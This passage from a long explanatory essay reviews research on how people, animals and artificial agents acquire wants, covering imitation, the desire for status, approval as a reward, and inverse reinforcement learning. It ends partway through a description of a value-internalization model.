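A monkey that keeps away from snakes has a new want, in the sense that it will take a detour to avoid one. But the want may be instrumental, because the monkey already wanted to stay unharmed and might only have learned that snakes are dangerous.

Food is a better case, since liking a vegetable is not obviously a means to anything. Leann Birch (1980) found out which vegetables preschool children preferred, then seated a child at lunch with several others who had the opposite preference. Over four days, many of the outnumbered children switched to the vegetable their companions chose. Even when their companions were later absent, they liked that vegetable more than they had at first, which suggests they had not merely been copying at the table. But they had also been eating more of it, so familiarity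 rather than imitation may explain part of the change.

Neither line of research included a devaluation test. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes one in which rats learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. After the experimenters made the sugar water repellent, the rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself, but the rats may just have been relying on the value they had stored for the cue before the sugar water became repellent.

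Children can acquire something similar by watching others. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which some children earned a reward that followed a visual cue, while others only watched their peers do so. Both groups were later more likely than a control group to do something that produced the cue without the reward. Researchers could combine the two designs by letting children watch their peers earn the reward, then making the reward worthless and measuring how long, if at all, the observers kept working for the cue.

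### Does copying change the choice or the value?

Reinforcement learning lets researchers ask which step of learning and choosing another person's behaviour affects. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) compared three hypotheses. In a simple example, a learner has to choose between a blue and a red symbol, each of which sometimes wins a point, and has just seen another player choose blue.

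Under "decision biasing", she leans towards blue on her next choice, but her estimate of its value stays where it was, so the influence soon fades. Under "model-based imitation", she works out how much the other player seems to value each symbol, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. She keeps that estimate separate from her own and consults it when she chooses. Under "value shaping", the other player's choice raises the value of blue in her own estimates, as though she had won a point with it herself:

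Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ[1 − Q(d)]

Here d is the option the other player chose, Q(d) is the value the learner gives it, and αᵢ is the learner's imitation rate. A chimpanzee's token gained value with each grape by the same rule, except that here the learner watches a choice instead of receiving a reward. If αᵢ is 0.2 and blue starts at 0, blue's value rises to 0.2 after one observed choice, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three, although the learner has won nothing.

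In the first two experiments, with 24 and 44 participants, people chose between pairs of abstract symbols and sometimes saw another player's choice, but never whether it won. They believed the other player was a fellow participant, but the choices came from a computer, which picked the better symbol either 80 or 20 per cent of the time. The researchers mixed people's own choices with observed ones in runs of varying length to test whether the influence of several observations added up and whether it lasted beyond the next choice.

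They tested the hypotheses in two ways. First, they turned each into a model, added a model in which people ignored the other player, and fitted them all to every participant's choices, penalising models for extra adjustable parameters. When the other player was good, value shaping best explained the choices of an estimated 90 per cent of participants in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. When the other player was bad, the model in which people ignored that player did best. Value shaping also did best in a differently designed experiment with 302 people, though for only about half of them.

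Second, the researchers simulated each model and compared its choices with real ones. In the real data, an observation still influenced the second choice people made for themselves after it. Decision biasing could not reproduce this effect. Value shaping and model-based imitation both could, though value shaping matched the data somewhat better. The evidence that copying has a lasting effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that people copy without modelling the other player. Najar and colleagues suggest that people may infer others' goals when they have no other information, as when they cannot try the options for themselves.

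Each choice in the experiment led directly to a point won or lost, and so short a task can't distinguish a higher learned value from an extra reward or a stronger disposition to choose. Over a longer period, their effects on choice would differ. If watching others raises only the learned value of blue, a run of losses will lower it, but if it makes choosing blue rewarding in itself, blue can stay attractive however often it loses. This distinction matters a great deal for the origin of wants, because only an effect that makes the choice itself rewarding could supply the small standing reward that would make a miser keep his notes. The participants in these experiments presumably cared about the symbols only for the points.

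### Who gets copied

People do not copy everyone equally. Najar and colleagues found that participants' own wins and losses changed their values more than the other player's choices did, even when the other player was doing better than they were. Participants also copied good players more than bad ones, though they never saw the results of those players' choices. The researchers' explanation is that people copy more when the other player chooses what they already think best, and less otherwise. This works well if the learner is roughly right at the start, but a learner with mistaken tastes would come to trust people who share them.

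People can rely on reputation instead of this kind of checking. In the experiment with 302 people, half of the participants saw the other player's score on an intelligence test. Only that half copied the better player significantly more than the worse one, although the rest saw the same sort of choices.

In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an evolutionary explanation for why reputation matters so much. It is hard to judge directly who is worth learning from, so people look for those whom others already seek out and respect. They defer to these people freely, in exchange for the chance to watch them closely, whereas they defer to bullies out of fear. Since a learner often can't tell which habits made a hunter successful, it may help to copy him broadly, including his tastes and ambitions. Wants that have nothing to do with his success could spread this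 way.

High status is not enough to make people imitate someone who seems too remote from them. Rigoli and Lennon list similarity to the observer, skill and high status among the things that make a person more likely to be imitated, along with, especially for children, a sign that the person means to teach. They conjecture that French serfs in the Middle Ages mostly copied other serfs, because nobles and clergy seemed a different order of being. They also suspect that because most Americans now describe themselves as middle class, poorer Americans are more willing to adopt the wants of richer ones. These examples illustrate their theory but don't test it.

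### How far wants differ between cultures

If people take many of their wants from those around them, societies should differ in what their members want. The best-known comparison uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Around 2000, Henrich and colleagues had people in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers, play the game. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon made low offers and almost never refused them. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players offered more than half, and others refused such offers.

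These differences are large, but offers don't directly measure what people want, because two people who want money equally could play quite differently. A person who offers half may care about the other player's share, expect the other player to refuse anything less, or be following a rule about how to divide a windfall. In the New Guinea societies, a large gift puts the recipient under an obligation, so he has a good reason to decline it even if he wants the money.

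When wants differ between societies, imitation may not be the reason. Henrich and colleagues found higher offers in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on working together, and people may learn from that experience directly. Rigoli and Lennon think that people learn both from their own experience and by imitation, and that the two often have opposite effects. In their view, when a society changes, people learn new values from their own rewards and punishments, while imitating those around them preserves the old ones. For example, children born after a famine might keep stocking the cellar as their parents do, even when the shops have long had a reliable supply of bread.

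## Is the desire for status learned or inborn?

What people want varies between societies, but in most societies they seem to want others to think well of them. A herder may seek respect by owning many cattle, a scholar by collecting degrees, and a teenager by gathering followers online. Nobody is born wanting followers, so people must learn what brings respect where they live. The dispute is over whether the desire for respect is itself learned. It may be inborn, a product of evolution, or children may acquire it because other people's approval so often comes with food, comfort and help.

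### The case for a fundamental motive

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews research from psychology, economics, public health and other fields, and concludes that the desire is fundamental. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems useful to their own goals. A supervisor who got his job through his uncle may have power over his staff but no status among them. Status also differs from being liked, since people can be fond of a friend without looking up to him.

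They set four criteria for calling a motive fundamental. Satisfying or frustrating it must affect long-term well-being and health, not just momentary mood. It must drive many kinds of behaviour in many settings. It must not be a by-product of another motive, the way a child's desire for ice cream is a by-product of hunger. And it must appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

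Broad evidence links status to well-being. When business students left university for work, their happiness rose or fell with their status. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of other motives did. Researchers in another study exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those with lower standing in their communities were more likely to develop an infection.

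Many of these studies rely on people's own reports of their status, and a gloomy person may underrate both their status and how well their life is going. Experiments avoid this problem. In one, researchers gave participants false counts of how many group members had nominated them as leader and how many had wanted them in the group. Each count affected self-esteem independently of the other.

People also make sacrifices for status and react strongly when they might lose it. Of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a better job title, and file clerks preferred becoming "data storage specialists" to earning more. In an analysis of 208 studies, the stress hormone cortisol rose more than three times as much when others might judge people badly as when there was no such threat. Among the Tsimane', who hunt and gather in the Amazon, men who earn more spend a larger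 share of their income on things like watches and radios. Some people choose a low rank, but later studies suggested they thought their group expected it of them.

The third criterion matters most for whether the desire is inborn. Anderson and colleagues focused on whether people want status only to belong. In several studies, status predicted well-being or self-esteem even after the researchers controlled for how much others accepted or liked the person. But status also brings influence, help and first claim on scarce goods. People could learn to want status for these benefits, and might then come to want it for its own sake.

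Anderson and colleagues concede that even without evolutionary arguments, present social conditions would probably produce a broad desire for status, because status differences seem to arise in every human group and high rank brings many rewards. A learned desire could meet all four criteria if everyone had the same reasons to learn it. The review therefore gives good evidence that the desire for status is strong and widespread, but much weaker evidence that it is inborn.

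### Did evolution aim people at status?

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more direct argument about evolution. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intended. Evolution has no intentions, but writers on AI often cite birth control as proof that it failed to align people to reproductive success. Some add that it could not have succeeded, because selection could make people like sugar or a pretty face but not want something as abstract as the spread of their genes.

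The post offers status as a counterexample. When a man learns that a beautiful woman is infertile, he usually finds her no less attractive, which suggests that selection attached his desire to visible features. No similar list of sights and sounds seems to define status. People spend decades seeking it in professions their ancestors never knew, and they compete for reputation on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. So evolution seems to have produced creatures that apply their full intelligence to an abstract goal.

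The author also raises the main objection to this argument: we may be defining "status" after the fact, as whatever people evolved to pursue. If they had evolved to pursue something slightly different, we would have called that "status" and marvelled at how precisely evolution had produced a desire for it. One commenter said that learning that grooming is a mark of status among some primates had not made him seek out more grooming. Another argued that long-term planning does not require a single, precisely defined goal, and that most people have a loose collection of motives related to status.

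Money is abstract, like status, and people plan their lives around it, but nobody supposes that evolution gave them a concept of money. The argument therefore shows that people can come to pursue abstract social goals, but leaves open whether evolution supplied the goal or only the materials from which each person learns it.

### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to making advanced AI safe, proposes that the desire for status builds on an innate signal he calls Approval Reward. This signal makes it rewarding when other people feel good about us and unpleasant when they feel bad about us.

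Suppose a boy shows a drawing to his grandmother, whom he adores, and she smiles. The boy uses the same concept of happiness for himself and for other people, so recognising that she is happy makes him feel some of what he feels when he is happy. According to Byrnes, a circuit deep in the boy's brain responds to this feeling, and the response depends on whether he regards her as a friend or an enemy and on how much the encounter excites him. The circuit produces a strong reward because she is a friend, she matters to him, and her pleasure is directed at him. If she had frowned, the reward would have been negative.

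Ordinary reinforcement learning can account for much of the rest. The boy comes to value drawing, and then other things that have won him approval from people he admires. He seeks credit, avoids blame and follows the norms of his friends and idols. This would explain why what confers status varies so much. A thirteen-year-old who looks up to seventeen-year-olds will copy their clothes and may try not to dress like a forty-year-old.

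On this theory, prestige is not the original goal. If the boy brings his friend Zoe good news, her pleasure is itself rewarding to him, and her higher opinion of him is a bonus. Byrnes grants that a theory in which prestige is always the goal predicts roughly the same behaviour.

Approval Reward can occur when no one else is present. Byrnes thinks the brain's reward system responds to situations that resemble real approval in meaning, including imagined ones. Picturing a friend's approval gives a faint reward at once. He suspects that some people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that the result is part of what we call pride. A girl whose friends like baggy jeans can enjoy wearing hers when she is alone. Imagined admiration might also supply the small daily reward that would keep a miser from spending his banknotes.

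Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people regard some of their wants as their own and others as temptations. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants and reading as an addiction. If his friends admired readers instead, he would blame restlessness for his walks. Byrnes's explanation is that thinking about himself reminds the man of how he looks to others, so he enjoys thinking of himself as a walker only if his friends admire walkers.

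People can desire approval even when it doesn't raise their status. A powerful man who surrounds himself with flatterers enjoys their reactions, although their praise may do nothing for his reputation. In a comment on *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Byrnes adds that people might become addicted to flattering digital friends. If people had evolved to want status itself, they should lose interest in such praise once they realised it was empty, whereas Approval Reward could keep them seeking it.

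Nobody has found the circuit. Byrnes places it in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures that help control hunger and other basic drives. As far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neurons that would register someone as a friend or enemy. He also accepts that several circuits could have evolved to produce the behaviour he attributes to one. For now, the main argument for Approval Reward is that it would explain many familiar habits together. That is a reason to look for the circuit, but a theory could easily explain that much after the fact and still be wrong.

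### Who was the first to punish?

One reader objected that Approval Reward can explain why people follow norms but not why they began to enforce them. If Doris likes honesty, Carol can win her approval by being honest. Carol can also win it by scolding a liar, but only if Doris takes the scolding as a sign that Carol values honesty. She would not do so unless she had already seen people punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever punished anyone, punishment would earn no approval, so nobody would start. Concern for victims might have started it for harmful violations, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

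Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. In the first step, punishment begins without any norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose. Beth's pleading threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. After seeing many such quarrels, everyone learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. In the second step, Carol uses this knowledge. She gets angry at Ella for lying, expects Doris to conclude that Carol cares about honesty, and finds the thought of Doris's approval rewarding.

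The reader found this plausible but wanted more detail on how a person's brain comes to treat a friend as an enemy, which Byrnes says he has not worked out. The reply also shows that Approval Reward cannot explain norm enforcement by itself, because anger or some other motive must start the pattern that approval then maintains.

### Can general learning do the work?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, suggests a simpler origin for norm enforcement. People and other animals tend to prefer what is familiar, and unexpected events often make them uncomfortable. A child who sees someone behave oddly may feel uneasy and become less friendly. This punishes the odd behaviour even if the child does not mean to punish anyone or know that a norm exists. It would explain hostility to harmless but unusual clothing at least as well as a quarrel over dinner does.

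Heyes argues against the view that people inherit mental machinery made specially for learning and enforcing norms. Supporters point out that norms exist in every society, matter a great deal and appear early in childhood. Heyes replies that societies facing similar problems may arrive at similar solutions, and that reading is also important, though it is far too recent for evolution to have built machinery for it. Early development would be evidence of special machinery only if children showed an ability before they had enough experience to learn it. Adults smile, scold and talk about fairness over picture books, so children have plenty to learn from.

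Heyes also explains how a norm could come to motivate a child who expects no reward. Victorian children learned to stand when an adult entered the room. At first, a child might have stood because it brought smiles and attention. After many repetitions, the feeling of standing up in that setting would itself have become rewarding, because smiles had so often followed it. The norm is internalised by the same kind of association that gives a poker chip its value. Heyes thinks the child would then stand for the sake of standing, though she notes that habit could also keep the behaviour going. The child would learn to think about what others expect, and to feel guilt or shame, only later and largely through conversation.

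All this assumes that smiles are rewarding to begin with. One account of cultural evolution proposes that children learn this too. A contented parent brings food, warmth and gentle handling, while an angry one shouts. Children use general learning abilities, present from early on, to make the connection, and come to value a parent's approval much as they come to value the sight of chocolate. They can then learn norms from other people's reactions without first experiencing the consequences of their actions. A child whose mother scolds him for picking a poisonous mushroom can learn to avoid it without eating it, and a farmer whose neighbour frowns at his technique can change it without waiting a year for the crop to fail. This works only if the teacher and the learner want roughly the same outcome, which is most likely within families and in groups that hunt together.

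Like Mill's explanation of the miser, the view that approval gets its value from food and comfort makes it hard to see why anyone would put approval first. On this view, approval should be worth no more than food and comfort, yet some people give up comfort, and even their lives, to keep the good opinion of others. Even a slight inborn reward for approval would remove this difficulty.

Heyes accepts something close to that. She thinks evolution gave people a "greater sensitivity to social rewards", along with a tendency to attend to faces and voices. She also doubts that experiments in which players pay to punish cheats reveal a special motive to enforce norms. People rarely punish at their own expense when nobody is watching, and experimenters always watch the players in a laboratory, so the players may be trying to please or impress them. This explanation of norm enforcement relies on a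 desire for approval, so it can't also explain where that desire came from. Heyes and Byrnes both think that people inherit a reward system that responds to others and that learning builds much of the rest, but they disagree about how specific the inherited part is.

### Artificial fish that kept company

Such theories are hard to test on children, because no one can raise a child without any approval. Researchers can, however, choose exactly which rewards an artificial animal receives. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) is based on an earlier experiment with zebrafish. Fish raised among companions with one type of colouring later preferred to be near fish of that type, whatever their own colouring.

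The researchers built eight virtual fish, four orange and four blue, and trained each colour group in its own plain white cup. Each fish saw through a camera in its head and learned by reinforcement. It was rewarded only for curiosity, not for being near other fish. A network predicted what the fish would see after each movement, and the worse the prediction, the larger the reward.

After a million steps of training, the researchers switched learning off and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. On average, the fish spent 85.9 per cent of their time near the familiar colour, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Five spent more than 90 per cent of their time there, and the other three spent 55 to 63 per cent. When all eight shared a tank, they stayed closer to their own group.

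McGraw and colleagues explain why curiosity led the fish to prefer the familiar. During training, the other fish were the least predictable things in sight, so watching them brought the most reward. The fish then kept this preference because they had stopped learning. If they had continued, the researchers think they would have kept looking for surprises and probably would not have come to prefer their own group. Young animals may also have a limited period for such learning, as when a chick becomes attached to the companions it sees soon after hatching.

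The study shows that a system can learn to seek company without any social reward. It doesn't show that real fish learn this way. The artificial fish may have been drawn to the colour orange rather than to other fish, since neither experiment offered them orange objects that were not fish.

The fish's preference for a particular shoal is very different from a desire for status. Anderson and colleagues distinguish belonging to a group from ranking highly in it, and the experiments tested only something like belonging. No fish could admire another or defer to it. A fish could satisfy its preference by swimming to the right shoal, whereas someone who seeks status has to change what others think of him. To show that general learning can produce a desire for status, researchers would need agents that respond to one another's merits, and would have to test whether an agent still seeks esteem once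 esteem no longer brings any other reward.

### What a machine would need

If the desire for status is fundamental because evolution built it in, a machine would need an equivalent motive from its designers or its training, as well as the ability to recognise status in unfamiliar forms. If the LessWrong argument is right, training might supply both without anyone defining status, as natural selection did. But if social conditions are enough to produce the motive, as Anderson and colleagues allow, the machine might only need to learn among people who give more help and resources to those they respect. It would then acquire at least an instrumental desire for status.

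Byrnes's theory implies that to want status as people do, a machine would need a reward signal that depended on how others felt about it, and some way of telling what they felt. The signal would have to give some people's feelings more weight than others' and respond to imagined approval as well as real approval. A machine without such a signal could still work hard for a good reputation, but it would have no reason to care about that reputation once it stopped being useful.

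On Heyes's account, the machine would need fewer specialized built-in mechanisms but more experience with people. It would start with general learning abilities, some sensitivity to social rewards, and a tendency to attend to people. It would then need long experience of people whose approval was regularly followed by other rewards. To care about people's expectations as well as their smiles, it would also have to learn to represent those expectations, which children do largely by talking with others. The artificial fish had general learning abilities and company, but their companions never approved or disapproved of anything they did.

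## Can a machine take over a goal by watching people or being praised?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes argues that learning facts about the world by watching people doesn't by itself give a machine a goal. In his example, a machine watching Ahmed stand in a queue could learn that he wants ice cream, that people who wait there get some, and that nobody minds, all without wanting to join the queue.

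An onlooker who already likes ice cream will react differently, because he now knows how to get some. Likewise, a robot that receives reward for charging its battery could watch another robot plug itself into a wall socket and then start looking for sockets. So watching can give a machine new instrumental wants, if it can connect what it sees with something it already wants. But Byrnes denies that watching alone can give it a new final want.

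This argument applies even if the machine is good at working out what people want, because it can understand a want without sharing it. A hunter may understand very well what a deer wants, and use that to kill it. People often pick up wants as well as facts from one another, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives. For example, seeing someone on a skateboard makes you more likely to take up skateboarding if you admire them and less likely if you despise them. Najar and colleagues found that seeing another player choose an option can raise its value to the observer, as though the observer had won a point. This fits Byrnes's view if people inherit some such response.

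Byrnes offers an argument but no experiment, and he applies it to future systems that would learn the way he thinks brains do. Imitation learning is different because it trains a system to do what other people did, as pretraining does with text. Designers can also tie a machine's reward to other people's goals or reactions. They have tried this in several ways, and in each case it matters how much the machine learned and how much its designers supplied.

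### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour which reward the observed agent seems to pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that engineers often prefer this to copying the behaviour itself when a system has to outperform the person or work in new surroundings. The method needs some assumption about how rewards lead to actions. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", so they usually take the better option but sometimes slip:

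P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ_R(s,a))

The left side is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Q_R(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action, if R is the reward they pursue. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we get the probabilities by calculating the right side for every option and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. They choose at random when β = 0 and rarely make a mistake when β is large.

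Suppose queueing is worth 2 to Ahmed, walking past is worth 1, and β is 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so he queues on 73 per cent of afternoons. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm works backwards from the 73 per cent, searching for a reward that would make this behaviour likely.

More than one desire fits Ahmed's behaviour. A difference of 10 between the two options, with β at 0.1, also gives 73 per cent, so a strong desire that he pursues carelessly looks the same as a weak one that he pursues carefully. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that some ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows β and has complete knowledge of the behaviour. It also describes two ways of changing a reward that leave noisily rational behaviour exactly the same.

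One change is to give the reward in advance. Instead of rewarding Ahmed for the ice cream, we could reward him for joining the queue and take the reward back if he left without any. With suitable amounts he would make the same choices, so this ambiguity does little harm. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result about advance rewards to a broader class of problems. The other change matters more for the study of wants. Suppose the kiosk has ice cream on four days out of five, and Ahmed finds out only at the counter. He might get a reward of 5 for ice cream, or a reward of 4 for reaching the counter, with or without ice cream. Both average 4, so an observer who has seen only this kiosk cannot tell whether he wants ice cream or wants to reach the counter. If the freezer broke for good and Ahmed knew it, he would stop coming only if ice cream was what he wanted.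 This devaluation test works because it changes what his actions lead to.

### The man who hates ice cream

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a deeper problem, which observing Ahmed in more places may not solve. They model a person as a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

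Suppose Ahmed now queues every day. He may like ice cream and be good at getting what he likes. Or he may hate it and plan so badly that he always does the opposite of what would suit him. In the formula, this reverses the signs of both β and Q, which cancel, so the probabilities do not change. Or he may want nothing and have a planner that makes him queue regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

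Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. By this measure, "loves ice cream and plans well" and "hates ice cream and plans perversely" are about equally simple, because their programs differ by only two minus signs. The explanation on which Ahmed wants nothing is close to the simplest of all, since it takes little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible account of a real person would probably be longer, because it would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what she will pay for wine by less. The paper argues that the sensible account is longer but doesn't prove it, and the result also depends on choosing a reasonable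 programming language.

In a LessWrong post, Armstrong gives a smaller example. A device keeps pressing a red button. If an outsider flips a switch, the device presses a blue button instead, until the outsider flips the switch back. The device might want to press red, and the switch overrides that want. It might want to press blue, and the switch removes whatever was stopping it. Or the switch might change what it wants. Even if we know everything the device will ever do, we can't tell from that whether it has acquired a new want.

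One commenter objected that ordinary observations rule out absurd theories about what people want. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he rejected the theory that he wanted to be stabbed. But a perverse planner, who wanted to be stabbed and did the exact opposite of what he wanted, could also have made the sandwich. The commenter rejected this explanation because he already knew that people seldom want to stab themselves and seldom do the exact opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs "normative assumptions", and think people can read one another's wants because they share them. Armstrong does not want to abandon inverse reinforcement learning, but he thinks that someone has to state these assumptions in enough detail for a machine to use them, and that this is harder than it looks.

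A machine that infers people's wants relies on assumptions that it did not get from watching them. The commenter is right that a few rough assumptions rule out many absurd rewards, and for simple tasks they may be all an engineer needs.

### Learning that someone wants coffee

A machine can correctly infer a person's goal without adopting it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot could learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They propose giving the robot a single fixed objective, to obtain reward for the human. The robot does not know at first what that reward is, and it gets better at obtaining it as it learns.

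They describe this as a game between a human and a robot, and illustrate it with office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ (theta) and a staple at 1 − θ, and only she knows θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and both players receive whatever the result is worth to her.

If θ is 0.49, she does best on her own by making two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot infers from this that she strongly prefers staples, it will make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should not always assume that people are trying to get the most for themselves immediately.

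The robot makes staples, but it doesn't want them for their own sake. If it learned that the human now wanted string instead, it would stop. Its final want never changes, and it learns from her only what would satisfy that want. To make the robot adopt the human's goal as its own, a designer would have to use the inferred reward as the robot's reward.

### Altruism from onion soup

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested whether an agent could learn a group's degree of altruism by observing its members, as a child might. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*.

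Each player controlled a chef who had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second chef worked in the other half of the kitchen and had to walk much further for onions. The player could help by leaving an onion on a small bridge between the halves, but this left less time for their own soups. The second chef called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Players did not know that a computer controlled it.

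In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. The gap is about four tenths of a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped heavily. We can't be sure that culture caused the gap, because women made up 78 per cent of the White players and 52 per cent of the Latino ones, and the researchers mention gender and political leaning as other influences on how people played. Experience within the game also mattered. In the second round the participants took the disadvantaged side, and those who received help gave away markedly more onions in the third round than in the first.

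To train the agents, the researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short stretches of play. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the onion went into the player's own pot or onto the bridge. They described every moment with 18 numbers, such as where the chef stood and whether there was an onion on the bridge. A neural network turned these numbers into a reward. The researchers trained an agent to maximise that reward, compared the situations it got into with those people got into, and adjusted the network to give more reward for whatever people did more often than the agent. Then they retrained the agent and repeated the cycle. They did this separately for each group and for two artificial sets of examples, one in which chefs always shared and one in which they never did.

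The reward inferred from Latino players was higher for sharing, relative to cooking, than the reward inferred from White players. The same was true in six kitchens with new layouts. These comparisons measure how much reward a path to the bridge would earn compared with a path to the pot, so they describe the inferred reward more than what an agent went on to do.

A final test did count actions, in this case donations. An agent received a salary at intervals, paid expenses at every step, and could donate one unit of money at a time to a poorer agent. Its reward gave a weight of 1 to having money of its own, and a weight to the other agent's having money of 0.27 in the version based on Latino players and 0.08 in the version based on White players. It also lost a point whenever it ran out of money. The "Latino" agent donated more often, and both versions tended to give when they had plenty of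 money and the other agent had none. No one had shown them any donations, so they were not copying actions.

But the researchers themselves did much to transfer the value to the new task. They decided that "the other chef has an onion" corresponded to "the other agent has money", and they put the weights into the new reward by hand. After that, it would have been surprising if the agent with the larger weight had donated less. The researchers acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias, and that nobody has checked whether Latino and White people differ in this donation game the way their agents do.

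The agents' concern for others therefore has two sources. Its strength came from observed behaviour, since the researchers did not choose 0.27 or 0.08 themselves, but they did decide that the agents would pursue the inferred reward. Another program could have used the same numbers to predict which players would be easiest to exploit. Once in place, an inferred weight works like one written by a designer. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a household agent with designer-written weights, which scores its actions by several values and weights those values according to its persona. Its designers left out power because they saw no natural place for it in the daily life of a single agent in a home.

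Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggests in a University of Washington news release (2025) that companies could use the approach to tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. According to the release, the method still needs testing with more groups, competing values and harder problems. Oliveira and colleagues warn that such a system could learn a group's prejudices in the same way it learns admirable values.

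### Agents that copy their neighbours' goals

An agent could also adopt the goals it sees others pursue, without first inferring rewards. Antunes, Nunes and Coelho (2014), in *The Geometry of Desire*, propose agents of this kind, based on René Girard's theory that people borrow their desires from others they take as models. Many artificial agents at the time had separate components for beliefs, desires and intentions, and the designer usually supplied the desires. Antunes and colleagues wanted agents to get some of their desires from one another.

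Each agent in this design has a goal and a set of policies for pursuing it. A rule called a meta-policy determines when the agent adopts a goal or a policy from a neighbour. One mechanism makes the agent behave more like its model, meaning whoever it imitates. Another represents the rivalry Girard described by making the agent try to outdo its model. The policies change through a process like natural selection, in which programs vary and the better ones survive.

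The paper also describes how two people can create a desire that neither had before. A takes a chance movement by B as a sign that B wants an object, and hurries to get it first. B sees A hurrying and begins to want it, which seems to prove A right. The same thing could happen in machines that use the value-shaping rule from the experiments on human imitation. With an imitation rate of 0.2, A's value for the object rises from 0 to 0.2 after the chance movement. A reaches for it, and B's value rises to 0.2. B reaches in turn, and A's value rises to 0.36. If they carry on, both values approach 1, although neither has gained anything from the object. If one of them obtained it and found it useless, ordinary learning would start to lower that one's value for it, unless the other was still reaching for it.

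Antunes and colleagues did not run this example, and they give no numerical results. They report a preliminary exploration in which agents' success depended partly on the conditions in which they happened to be tested, and argue that unlucky agents benefit from imitating those that developed in better conditions. Even in this design, a hidden measure of success, much like a reward function, helps determine which behaviour survives. Antunes and colleagues also note that artificial societies have a beginning, whereas no human or animal society starts from nothing. Someone has to give the first artificial agents something to pursue and write the rule that determines when a neighbour's goal is worth copying.

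### A caregiver who leaves

Praise influences a learner more directly than example does, because it can serve as reward. But praise stops when the person giving it leaves, and behaviour that depends on reward normally fades once the reward stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, modelled how a child might keep a value after a parent has left the room.

Their learner was a program that moved about a five-by-five grid. Each grid held a green square and three obstacles in random places. The learner could turn on the spot or move forward. It lost 0.045 points each time it moved forward, and the surroundings gave no other reward or penalty. While a caregiver was present, the learner received 0.4 points for reaching the green square, after which a new grid appeared. An episode lasted 20 steps.

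With the caregiver there, the learner steadily improved until it did about as well as possible. In another version, she left after 6,000 episodes, and performance quickly dropped to zero. While she was there, the learner lost 0.18 points getting to a green square four steps away but gained 0.4 for reaching it. After she left, it only lost the 0.18, so its best policy was never to move forward.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second neural network, which they call an internal social reward model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict how much reward she would give for a particular action in a particular situation. Once she had gone, its predictions took the place of her rewards. The learner's total reward, U, was

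U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

R_e is the reward from the surroundings, here a penalty for moving. R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when she is present and 0 when she is absent, so the learner always gets exactly one of R_s and R_i.

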